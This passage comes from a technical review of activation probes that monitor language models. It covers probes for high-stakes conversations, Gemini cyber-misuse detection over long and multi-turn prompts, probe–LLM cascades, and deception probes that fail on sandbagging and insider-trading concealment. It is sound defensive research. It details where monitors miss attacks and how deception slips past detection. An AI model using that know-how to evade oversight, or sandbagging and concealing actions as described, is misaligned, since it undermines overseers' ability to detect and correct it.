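| Model | Mean AUC, original | Mean AUC, Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.905 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 32 | 0.897 | 0.887 |

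Moving from synthetic texts to the outside datasets lowered the probes' performance by 6 to 13%, whereas translating the texts lowered it by only about 1%. The "living room" latent, by contrast, failed in French. The high-stakes probes probably handled translation better because training on four languages favoured a direction that the languages share. McKenzie and colleagues had already found that probes trained on one of the four languages worked about equally well on the others.

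The test covers only part of what an Indonesian operator would face, because translated messages keep their original topics and situations, and messages written by Indonesian users would differ in those too. Wiryadi also looked for SAE latents that were more common in the probe's errors than in its correct predictions. On Llama, latents loosely related to technical infrastructure and finance were 10 to 15% more common in the errors. Wiryadi found nothing useful on Gemma.

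### Adding labelled examples from deployment

For the four datasets with development examples, the team tried several ways to use them:

- Start from the probe trained on synthetic texts and train it for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on deployment examples, half high-stakes and half low-stakes.
- Train a new probe on the deployment examples alone.
- Train a new probe on the synthetic and deployment examples together, with each deployment example repeated five times.

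The first method worked best overall. McKenzie and colleagues report that 32 deployment examples raised the mean AUC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 raised it above 0.97. The exact size of the first gain is uncertain because 0.91 matches the average over all six datasets, and this experiment used only four of them.

The synthetic start gave a large advantage over deployment examples alone when there were few of them. The advantage shrank as their number grew but had not disappeared at 256. Checkervarty later measured how far real examples go by themselves on the same four datasets, using Gemma-3-27B and softmax pooling:

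| Deployment examples | Synthetic start (McKenzie and colleagues) | Deployment examples alone (Checkervarty) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | – |
| 30 or 32 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 80 | – | 0.90 |
| 170 | – | 0.94 |
| 256 | Above 0.97 | – |
| 350 | – | 0.95 |
| 590 | – | 0.96 |

The columns come from different language models, so small differences between them mean little. Checkervarty also mixed examples from all four sources, while McKenzie and colleagues seem to have adapted to one source at a time. That should matter only slightly, because in Checkervarty's fits a probe typically got half of its total improvement from 12 examples of the target source or from 16 mixed ones. The effect of mixing is much too small to explain the gap at about 30 examples.

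With 256 examples, the adapted probe also outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. However, the team gave the LLM classifiers no deployment examples, so this doesn't show that probes make better use of such examples.

### The synthetic probe as a prior

Training on 32 examples alone leaves the probe's direction w mostly undetermined. If a mean-pooled probe is trained by plain gradient descent, each update adds multiples of the examples' pooled activations to w, so 32 examples can change w along at most 32 of its 8,192 dimensions. In the other 8,160, w keeps its starting value, so starting from the synthetic probe's direction w₀ instead of zero preserves what was learned from the synthetic texts in those dimensions. This is only approximately true of the team's probes, which used a more complicated optimiser and other pooling rules.

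*Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2009) describes an older version of the idea, which Chelba and Acero introduced in 2004. They used the weights learned from the original data as a prior for a second model, which moves away from them only where the new data demand it. According to the paper, tests on four datasets showed that this beat training on either kind of data alone. *Model Adaptation* (2025) uses a penalty of the same kind in image recognition. For a probe, it means minimising

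loss on the deployment examples + λ‖w − w₀‖²

This is the L2 penalty, except that it pulls the weights towards the synthetic probe instead of towards zero.

McKenzie and colleagues used no such penalty, but they stopped training early, which has a similar effect. Their batches held up to 128 examples, so 20 epochs meant only 20 updates with 32 examples and 40 with 256.

A simple calculation shows why both kinds of data help. Let B be the squared distance between the synthetic direction and the best direction for deployment. Let V/n be the expected squared error of a direction estimated without bias from n deployment examples alone. The best weighted average of the two directions has an expected squared error of

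V / (n + V/B)

The synthetic probe is therefore worth V/B additional deployment examples. With the invented values B = 1 and V = 64, it is worth 64:

| Deployment examples | Error, synthetic only | Error, deployment only | Error, best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With 32 deployment examples, the direction trained only on them performs worse than the one trained on synthetic data, but the average of the two performs better than either. With 256 examples, including the synthetic direction still reduces the error by a fifth, and with 1,024 it makes little difference.

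The weights in the average also help explain why training on all the data together did no better. The 32 deployment examples made up only 2% of the combined training set, even after the team repeated them five times, whereas the best average in this example would give the deployment direction a weight of one third.

B reflects how GPT-4o's synthetic texts differ from real ones, so a better prompt can reduce it, but more texts from the same prompt cannot. Checkervarty had four language models write 600 texts each from a general definition of high stakes, and another 600 each from a prompt that also described the four kinds of test conversation. For probes trained on 590 of these texts and no real examples, adding the description raised the mean AUC by 0.03 to 0.11, depending on the model. With the more detailed prompt, the probes did not improve noticeably beyond 110 to 170 texts.

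### Finding the examples and setting a threshold

In the experiment, half of the added examples were high-stakes. An operator whose traffic is 1% high-stakes would have to label about 1,600 random conversations to find 16 high-stakes ones. An LLM can do most of this labelling cheaply if privacy rules allow it. Searching only the conversations that the synthetic probe scores highly would be quicker, but it would miss the high-stakes cases that the probe scores low, which are the most useful for training.

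Thirty-two examples are also too few to set a threshold. If a threshold's actual false positive rate is 1%, the chance that m random negatives all score below it is 0.99ᵐ. This chance first falls below 5% at m = 299, so an operator who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is under 1% needs at least 299 negatives that the probe did not train on. For a 5% rate, the minimum is 59.

Gao wanted a threshold that would give at most 5% false alarms with 95% confidence. With 69 negatives, the only one that qualified was the highest negative score. At that threshold, the activation probe raised false alarms on just 1% of negatives in the test set and caught 50% of positives, despite its AUC of 0.945. With more negatives, Gao could have certified a lower threshold and probably caught more positives.

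### Concepts that transfer less well

Starting with synthetic examples may work unusually well for detecting high stakes. Checkervarty ran the same tests on whether an assistant's reply follows the user's instruction, using six kinds of failure, such as refusing a harmless request or contradicting a supplied document. A probe trained on real examples from one source had a typical AUC of 0.87 on the other sources for high stakes, but only 0.59 for instruction-following. Synthetic texts written from a general definition were also a much weaker starting point for instruction-following, giving an AUC of 0.67 to 0.79 after 590 examples. With real examples alone, the instruction-following probe reached an AUC of 0.79 after 80 examples and 0.97 after 300.

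## Gemini misuse probes: trained on short prompts, used on long ones

McKenzie and colleagues tested their high-stakes probes on fairly short texts, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a probe trained on short prompts can catch most short attacks and still miss nearly every attack inside a very long prompt.

The probes are trained on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. They score the user's input, not the model's reply. The task is hard even for short prompts, because these requests resemble legitimate security work and, to a lesser degree, everyday programming.

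### Which data the team used where

| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless short questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
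| Disguised attacks (two sets) | No | No | Yes |

Even the ordinary short prompts differed between training, validation and testing. The training prompts came from one Google product, and the validation and test prompts came from another. Validation used only non-coding prompts, and the test set used only coding prompts.

The team made long prompts by adding public code repositories to short ones. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and a 100-token request would make up about one nine-thousandth of a prompt that long.

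This construction disadvantages any probe that averages. A real attacker might instead paste in a large malicious program and ask for improvements, which would spread the evidence over much more of the prompt.

### Five ways to score a long prompt

Kramár and colleagues compared mean and attention pooling with three rules designed to detect a short high-scoring passage. In most of their probes, a small neural network first turns each activation xⱼ into a shorter vector yⱼ.

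The moving-average probe, which comes from earlier work at Anthropic, has no such network. It trains a linear probe with mean pooling, then changes the rule when scoring new prompts:

Eⱼ = 0.5(w·xⱼ) + 0.5Eⱼ₋₁, with E₀ = 0

score = the largest Eⱼ

MultiMax, a new design, has H heads, each with its own learned vector vₕ. It takes each head's highest value anywhere in the prompt and adds them up:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

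The rolling attention probe, also new, computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. For one head,

score = maxₜ [ Σⱼ aⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ ], with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ)

where both sums run from token t − 9 to token t. It combines attention with the window rule from the high-stakes study.

Suppose the last token of a prompt is harmful and scores 20, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags the prompt if the total is above zero. Suppose also that q·yⱼ is 5 higher for the harmful token than for any other, which gives it 148 times the weight of each other token under attention pooling. The last column shows a harmless prompt in which one stray token scores 3 but gets no extra attention weight.

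| Rule | Harmful, 10 tokens | Harmful, 10,000 tokens | Harmless, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 18.8 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Maximum | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Moving average | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Rolling attention | 18.8 | 18.8 | −0.6 |

Attention pooling only delays the dilution that affects the mean. A token whose q·yⱼ exceeds all the others by g has a share of the total weight equal to

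exp(g) / (exp(g) + N − 1)

in a prompt of N tokens. To hold half the weight, it needs g = 6.9 among 1,000 tokens and g = 13.7 among 900,000. Short training prompts give the probe little reason to learn such a large gap.

The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer prompt has more chances to raise a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, but a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. Rolling attention reduces this risk because a single high-scoring token has to outweigh its nine neighbours. In the example, that token would still raise a false alarm if it also had a high attention weight.

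None of these rules requires going back over earlier tokens. An attention probe can keep just the running average A and the total weight Z for each head. When a token with weight a and value u arrives, the probe adds a to Z and then adds (a/Z)(u − A) to A. Rolling attention also needs the last ten weights and values and the highest window score so far.

### Error rates

These are the error rates in percent, with each threshold chosen on the short validation data:

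| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 5.35 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
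| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 32.0 | 2.53 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 | 27.4 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 20.9 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 2.04 |

Probes with mean or attention pooling missed 10 to 14% of short attacks but 88 to 99% of long ones. The attention probe also flagged none of the ordinary long prompts. These results show attention triggering too rarely on long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues write that it triggers too often and introduce MultiMax as the remedy.

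The maximum rules can raise too many false alarms. When the team trained a probe with attention and then scored prompts with MultiMax, the probe flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. A likely reason is that attention training does little to constrain the values of tokens that receive almost no weight, so some of these values can be high by accident, and taking the maximum selects them.

AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the best ones, tried about 2,500 probe designs. It produced designs similar to MultiMax without having any information about it. The final design combines the highest and lowest values across the prompt. Its result on long prompts is a slightly weaker test of generalisation, because the search used some long prompts to compare designs. Rolling attention did equally well without a search that used long prompts.

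The linear probes might have done better with a different training setup. In a side experiment on Gemma-2-9B, the team's linear probe had a median AUC of about 0.81 on datasets from the test of sparse autoencoders, while the original logistic regression had about 0.95. The team blame their training setup, which they had tuned for much larger probes. A better fit would probably help on short prompts, but averaging over a million tokens would still dilute a short request.

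That side experiment also had no length shift, and plain attention did as well in it as any of the new designs. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) independently found that an attention probe came close to mean pooling on short replies but was much worse on long ones. Balancing the classes narrowed the gap but did not close it. Mean pooling may have done better in that study because harmful replies tend to be harmful throughout.

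### Training on long prompts

Adding long prompts to the training data lowered the plain attention probe's weighted error to 2.38%, slightly lower than that of any probe trained only on short prompts. The attention probe could therefore handle long prompts but had not learned to do so from short ones.

This training took 22 times as many resources because of the need to move activations around, not because of the probe's size. If an activation has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, a single layer's activations for one 900,000-token prompt take up 7.4 gigabytes. The full set did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the team kept swapping data in and out during training.

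The miss rates on long attacks aren't fully comparable. The team excluded long attacks that shared a request with the short training data, and the other classifiers' miss rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 231 attacks. The 1.34% for the probe trained on long prompts does not, so its test set must have been different. Rolling attention missed seven of the 231 (about 3%), which is close enough that the extra expense of training on long prompts is hard to justify on this evidence.

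### What a better pooling rule didn't fix

Multi-turn attacks start innocently and become malicious over several messages. Rolling attention missed 26% of them, although it missed only 3% of long attacks. Other designs moved along a trade-off:

| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 5% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 20% |
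| Rolling attention | 26% | 11% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 32% | 7% |
| Attention | 36% | 3% |

The moving-average probe detects a high share of multi-turn attacks, but it also flags three quarters of harmless conversations about security. A pooling rule can find a suspicious passage, though the harm in a multi-turn attack often depends on how the messages relate to one another.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need varied training data as well as a suitable architecture. This is plausible, but every probe in their main comparison was trained on multi-turn examples, so it doesn't measure how much those examples helped. The training set had only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones, so adding more is an obvious thing to try. The harmless multi-turn test set is also small. Its rates correspond to 61 conversations, so each conversation accounts for 1.6 percentage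 points.

Every classifier also missed some of the attacks written to evade detection, and the team report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Choosing a threshold on the wrong kind of data

The weighted error combines all the test sets. The published values match the formula

(5A + 2H + 50F) / 57

where A is the average miss rate over the five sets of attacks, H is the average false positive rate on the two sets of harmless security prompts, and F is the average false positive rate on ordinary short and long prompts. For Flash, this gives (5 × 11.5 + 2 × 16.9 + 50 × 0.5) / 57, or 2.04%.

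F has a large weight because attacks are rare. Even so, the rolling attention probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If attacks are very rare, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber correct detections.

The team chose each threshold to minimise the same kind of weighted error on validation data, which contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. In effect, they lowered the threshold as long as doing so caught at least ten more percentage points of attacks for each extra percentage point of false alarms. They deliberately kept the validation data different from the test data so that the results would include the damage a shift does to the threshold.

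A MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.1% of ordinary short ones. Whether the probe ranks long attacks above ordinary long prompts can't be determined from error rates at one threshold. If it does, a higher threshold for long prompts, which the team did not test, would fix much of the problem. Setting one would require only harmless long prompts, which are easy to collect.

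The ranking of methods also depends on how heavily the error counts missed attacks. The team first gave them a weight of 1 and chose thresholds to match. Rolling attention then had an error of 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. But plain attention also scored 0.94% while missing 92% of long attacks. The team raised the weight to 5 because miss rates under the old one were extremely high. With the new weight, Flash and Pro are ahead of every probe, although the paper's text still describes one version of rolling attention as better than all the prompted models.

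### Choosing among random seeds

A probe that contains a neural network starts from random weights, so each training run produces a different probe. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the run with the lowest validation error. On average, the selected run's weighted test error was 0.8 percentage points lower than that of the run with the median validation error, but for the typical design the difference was only 0.3 points. For the moving-average probe, the selected run was slightly worse than the median run.

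Architecture mattered far more. The median run of the best design had an error of about 2.7%, compared with 6.4% for the median run of the linear probe with mean pooling.

Some runs did much better on the test data than the ones the team selected. The best run of one design reached 1.7%, which would have beaten Flash. Part of that is luck, because it is the best of 100 runs as measured on the test set. The rest is due to the validation data, since two runs can perform similarly on short prompts and very differently on long ones. The team suggest that a better mix of validation data might identify the good runs. Adding a few long prompts for validation would take much less compute than training on them.

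### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, let the prompt through.
- If it is τ₂ or higher, flag the prompt.
- If it is in between, ask an LLM classifier to decide.

The combination can be more accurate than the LLM alone. Suppose the probe's score is extreme on 95% of prompts, and the probe is wrong on 1% of those and 20% of the rest. The LLM is wrong on 2% of each group. Alone, the probe has an error rate of 1.95%, barely better than the LLM's. If the LLM handles only the prompts without extreme scores, the combined error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 2%, or 1.05%. This works only if the two make different mistakes. If the LLM were right about all the prompts with extreme scores, leaving those to the probe would only add errors.

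To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every validation prompt to the LLM. They calculate how the error changes if the probe instead clears the lowest-scoring prompts or flags the highest-scoring ones. These two changes don't affect each other, so they can repeatedly make whichever change adds the least error per LLM call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right where the LLM was wrong.

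A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the inference cost. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the prompts it sends to Flash. At one fiftieth of the cost, it would send about 2% of all prompts, if those are of typical length. The policy with the lowest error sent somewhat more, but the paper gives the figure as 8% in one place and 3% in another.

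The saving is far more certain than the gain in accuracy, because the confidence intervals for most of the options overlap and the team chose the best policies using test results. A mean-pooled probe would be a poor first stage for long prompts, however good the LLM behind it, because it misses nearly all long attacks.

### Probes in use later in 2026

Such cascades soon became common. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reported that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

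Reflection AI trained on long data, which takes more resources. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes training a probe for its Beam model on 52,387 conversations with a median length of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. Instead of pooling, the probe uses a small recurrent network that updates a fixed-size summary of the conversation at every token. This lets it use earlier messages to interpret a later one, which a maximum over short windows cannot do.

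The training labels were also more detailed. A language model split each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk. The researchers compared this with a single label per conversation, using the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. In one matched pair of probes, chunk labels raised this measure from 0.64 to 0.90 for finding harmful requests, but lowered it from 0.958 to 0.947 for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm. The extra labelling may therefore be unnecessary for flagging whole conversations.

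Reflection AI set its thresholds so that at most 5% of harmless validation conversations would raise an alarm. At the same thresholds, the rate varied widely between sources:

| Harmless conversations | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Coding sessions from an outside dataset | 0.6% |
| Synthetic conversations | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan, a data vendor | 19.3% |

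The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 points. Some of the outside coding sessions ran to about a million tokens, far longer than anything in training, and the recurrent probe still raised few false alarms. A probe with attention pooling over the whole conversation flagged 1.6% of the same sessions, and the recurrent probe kept its advantage in sessions longer than 128,000 tokens. Length alone therefore doesn't predict how far a threshold will drift. Subject probably mattered more than length, since the vendors' conversations were about cybersecurity and the outside sessions were mostly routine programming.

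## Deception probes that fail on new kinds of deception

All the attacks in Kramár and colleagues' tests were requests for help with hacking, though the prompts varied in length. Deception is a looser category that includes both a trader hiding the use of inside information and a model deliberately failing a test, so a probe trained on one kind may not detect another. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied how much of this failure comes from the direction a probe learns.

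They trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at layer 15, averaged over the tokens of the assistant's reply. The four datasets come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and the counts below exclude those labelled ambiguous. The last two columns give the AUC of a probe trained on the role-playing dataset and of one trained on the dataset being tested.

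| Dataset | What the model does | Honest | Deceptive | Role-playing probe | Own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | Plays a character with a reason to lie | 59 | 172 | – | – |
| Insider trading, report | Decides whether to admit using inside information | 194 | 61 | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | Answers a direct question after hiding it | 38 | 84 | 0.874 | 0.950 |
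| Sandbagging | Deliberately underperforms on some tasks | 375 | 246 | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The probes in the last column could use only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations vary most. Those directions therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies in every dataset, but the role-playing probe weights them badly. But some of that information may be specific to each dataset and have little to do with deception.

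### Searching for components that transfer

These 100 directions are principal components, which Kantamneni and colleagues also used in their PCA regression. Each one has the largest variance among the directions at right angles to those before it. If uᵢ is the unit vector for component i, a probe that uses only a set S of components computes

score(x) = b + Σ aᵢ(uᵢ·x), summed over the components i in S

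This is still an ordinary linear probe, with the direction Σ aᵢuᵢ. Leaving out a component removes its effect on the probe's score, which can help on new data.

Suppose honest and deceptive role-playing replies differ by three standard deviations on component A and by one on component B, and that the two are uncorrelated. LDA gives them weights of 3 and 1. In a new dataset, B still separates the classes by one standard deviation, but A may not behave as before:

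| Gap on A in the new data | AUC using A and B | AUC using B alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

Dropping A helps in the second and third cases, but nothing in the role-playing labels reveals this.

Yoo and Skapars first used labels from the new dataset to find out which components to keep. Their greedy search works as follows:

1. Start with no components.
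2. Try adding each remaining component in turn. Each time, train a probe on the role-playing data and measure its AUC on labelled target examples.
3. Keep the component that gives the highest AUC.
4. Repeat until no addition raises the AUC by more than 0.001.

With five-fold cross-validation on the target data, the search chose an average of 15 components for reports, 8 for confirmations and 14 for sandbagging. The AUC rose to 0.929 on reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the AUCs of the probes trained on those datasets.

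Yoo and Skapars treat these results as an upper bound because the search needs labelled examples of the new kind of deception. Testing on held-out examples doesn't remove the advantage of having these labels. Anyone with such labels could also train on them directly, which gave slightly better results.

The search may also succeed partly by luck. Even if the role-playing labels were random, each component's weight would have the right sign for the target about half the time, and the search would select those components. Repeating the search with shuffled role-playing labels would measure this effect, but the study does not include this control.

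The selected components differ greatly between targets. In searches on each full target dataset, the sets selected for reports and confirmations had no components in common, even though both datasets concern insider trading. Five components appeared in two of the three sets, compared with about four expected for random sets of the same sizes, and none appeared in all three. Different components can carry related information in new data, so the sets may have more in common than these counts suggest, but the search did not find one set that works for deception in general.

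### Why variance and probe weights are poor guides

A method for new kinds of deception has to choose components without target labels. The simplest rule is to keep those with the most variance. With the same number of components, this rule matched the search only on confirmations, where the ordinary probe already did well. Variance measures how much the role-playing replies differ along a component, and those replies could differ in topic or tone as easily as in honesty.

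Ranking components by their weight in the role-playing probe times their standard deviation did about as well as using the full activation. This rule keeps the components the probe already relied on, so in the example above it would keep A.

Even ranking components by their weights in a probe trained on the target data was unreliable. It worked well on reports, did worse than the greedy search on confirmations, and gave an AUC below 0.5 on sandbagging. A large weight shows that a component separates honest from deceptive target replies, but its sign may be reversed in role-playing. Since the final probe learns its signs from role-playing, a component like A in the third row would rank highly but make the probe worse. The rankings agreed with the greedy search on only four of 13 components for reports, one of seven for confirmations and four of 14 for sandbagging.

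### Choosing components by what they seem to mean

Yoo and Skapars then had GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 10 how useful each of the 100 components would be for detecting deception elsewhere. For each component, they gave it the eight role-playing examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and asked it to describe the contrast. The prompt asked for low ratings for components that reflected surface cues or task-specific phrasing. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs.

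A probe trained on role-playing with only these 19 components had an AUC of 0.881 on reports and 0.662 on sandbagging. The ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.706 on reports and the greedy search had 0.929, so using the 19 components closes 78% of the gap between them. On sandbagging it closes 25%. The 19 components did much better than the 19 with the most variance on both reports and sandbagging, and they did better than the remaining 81 on all three datasets.

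The descriptions suggest why sandbagging benefited less. Component 62, for instance, contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. That contrast applies to a trader's report to a manager, but a sandbagging model mostly answers multiple-choice questions, where there is nothing to deny.

The ratings were noisy. The judge described components 4, 7 and 8 in nearly the same way, as a contrast between denial and admission, but rated them 6, 3 and 4. It gave component 9 a 3 because the component seemed to separate talk of medical leave from talk of project status, yet the greedy search had used that component for both reports and sandbagging. Three of the five components that appeared in two greedy sets had the top rating. Chance alone would produce about one, and would produce three or more about 5% of the time.

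This is a better result than Kantamneni and colleagues got from a language model's ranking of SAE latents, but the evidence comes from just one language model, one layer and one training dataset, which has only 59 honest replies. The results on Confirmations are weak evidence about the method because the ordinary probe already did well there. The study also lacks a comparison with random sets of 19 components, which would show how much the ratings add beyond the effect of using fewer components. Finally, Yoo and Skapars ran no causal test, such as removing the chosen components while the model was running to see whether its behaviour changed, so the descriptions may not match what the components do in the model.

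### Results that depend on the setup

Bajwa and Poesio used the same language model but trained their deception probes on pairs of examples in which the assistant makes the same true statement. The system prompt describes the assistant as honest in one example and deceptive in the other. The probe uses only activations from the statement, which is cut off five words before its end. The best AUC was 0.992 on AI Liar, a set of 54 examples, but only 0.706 on role-playing.

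One explanation Bajwa and Poesio consider is that AI Liar resembles the training data. Its honest and deceptive versions have identical replies and differ only in the system prompt. A probe that detects whether the prompt has set up a lie would do very well on AI Liar but get little useful signal from role-playing, where the scenario is the same and the replies differ. Model size may matter too, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.964 on role-playing.

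Probes on smaller models also transferred badly between Apollo's role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets. Across five open models with one to nine billion parameters, probes averaged 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468 over 30 tests on a different one. Every probe trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging usually ranked deceptive replies below honest ones, with AUCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Reversing the scores would fix this, but an operator would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to do so.

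The lowest of these AUCs, 0.157, came from Llama-3.1-8B. Yoo and Skapars measured 0.606 on the same model and pair of datasets, but the two tests used different layers and different sets of labelled replies. A single transfer result is therefore weak evidence about what a model represents.

Changing the reply format can raise a probe's AUC under one pooling rule and lower it under another, so testing only one rule can lead to the wrong general conclusion about the format. A follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer, to test whether the original format had caused the failure. The AUC rose from 0.221 to 0.428 for a probe that averaged over the whole reply, but fell from 0.577 to 0.385 for a separately trained probe that averaged over only the last four tokens.

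More flexible probes don't seem to solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues tested six kinds of probe, including one that used products of activation dimensions, on four kinds of lying by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The probes' average AUCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.48 on kinds of lying they weren't trained on, compared with 0.93 for probes trained and tested on the same kind.

### Words that give the behaviour away

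The lowest scores in that comparison, between 0.12 and 0.19 for most probes, came from lies about knowledge. In this part of the Liars' Bench benchmark, a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that 125 of Llama-3.3-70B's 139 lies were denials of knowledge, while most honest replies claimed knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations, gives an AUC of 0.916.

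A probe can therefore score well here by detecting denials, or very badly if its training data associated admitting ignorance with honesty. One probe, trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, had an AUC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Al Zami and colleagues then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these 78 lies and 112 honest denials, the layer-40 probe's AUC was 0.779. This is still above the 0.733 reached by the best few percent of random directions, but the drop from 0.936 shows how much of the original score depended on wording. The lies and honest denials also answered different questions, so the probe could still have used the topic to distinguish them.

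*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines the same weakness in probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.08 to 0.38, where 1 is a perfect score. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. Probes on these models had an AUC of 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered text.

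The filtering result has two possible causes. The probes may have responded to words about sandbagging instead of sandbagging itself, or the model may represent its plan most clearly while writing about it, in which case filtering removes the most informative activations along with those words. The specially trained models avoid this problem, but a model trained to give wrong answers might not represent them as deceptive. Al Zami and colleagues cite work showing that models trained to lie often do not hold the belief they deny. An AUC of 0.51 could therefore mean that the probe failed or that there was no deception to detect.

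### A poor direction or no single direction

Poor transfer has two competing explanations. The first is that activations contain a direction that separates honesty from deception in general, but a probe trained on narrow data learns a different direction that happens to fit that data. If so, training on more varied deception should improve detection of kinds left out of the training data. The second is that the model represents different kinds of deception separately. If so, probes matched to each kind should beat any general probe, and adding other kinds to the training data should do little to improve detection of a kind that is still missing.

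A probe that detects every kind in its training set doesn't decide between them. Suppose K kinds of deception each have their own feature, all at right angles, and each feature separates its kind from honest replies by Δ standard deviations. A probe can add up the K features and detect every kind with an AUC of

Φ(Δ / √(2K))

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. For Δ = 4, this is 0.998 with one kind, 0.90 with five and 0.81 with ten. The general probe works moderately well although no general feature exists. It would still fail on an eleventh kind.

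*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on one kind of truth and lying often failed on another, but a probe trained jointly on all the kinds tested worked across them. The paper rightly concludes that poor transfer between pairs of datasets does not rule out a general direction. By the calculation above, however, the joint probe could also be a sum of directions that are each specific to one kind.

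The strongest argument for separate kinds comes from Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B with pairs of system prompts, many aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. These are averages over ten test datasets:

| Probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
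| Best specialised probe for each dataset, chosen on test data | 0.797 |

Choosing the best of 16 probes on test data inflates the last figure, but the result can't be due to luck alone. The probe that was best on one half of a dataset was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Still, matching the kind of deception closes less than half of the gap to probes trained on each dataset, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The datasets must also differ in other ways that affect probes, including format and topic.

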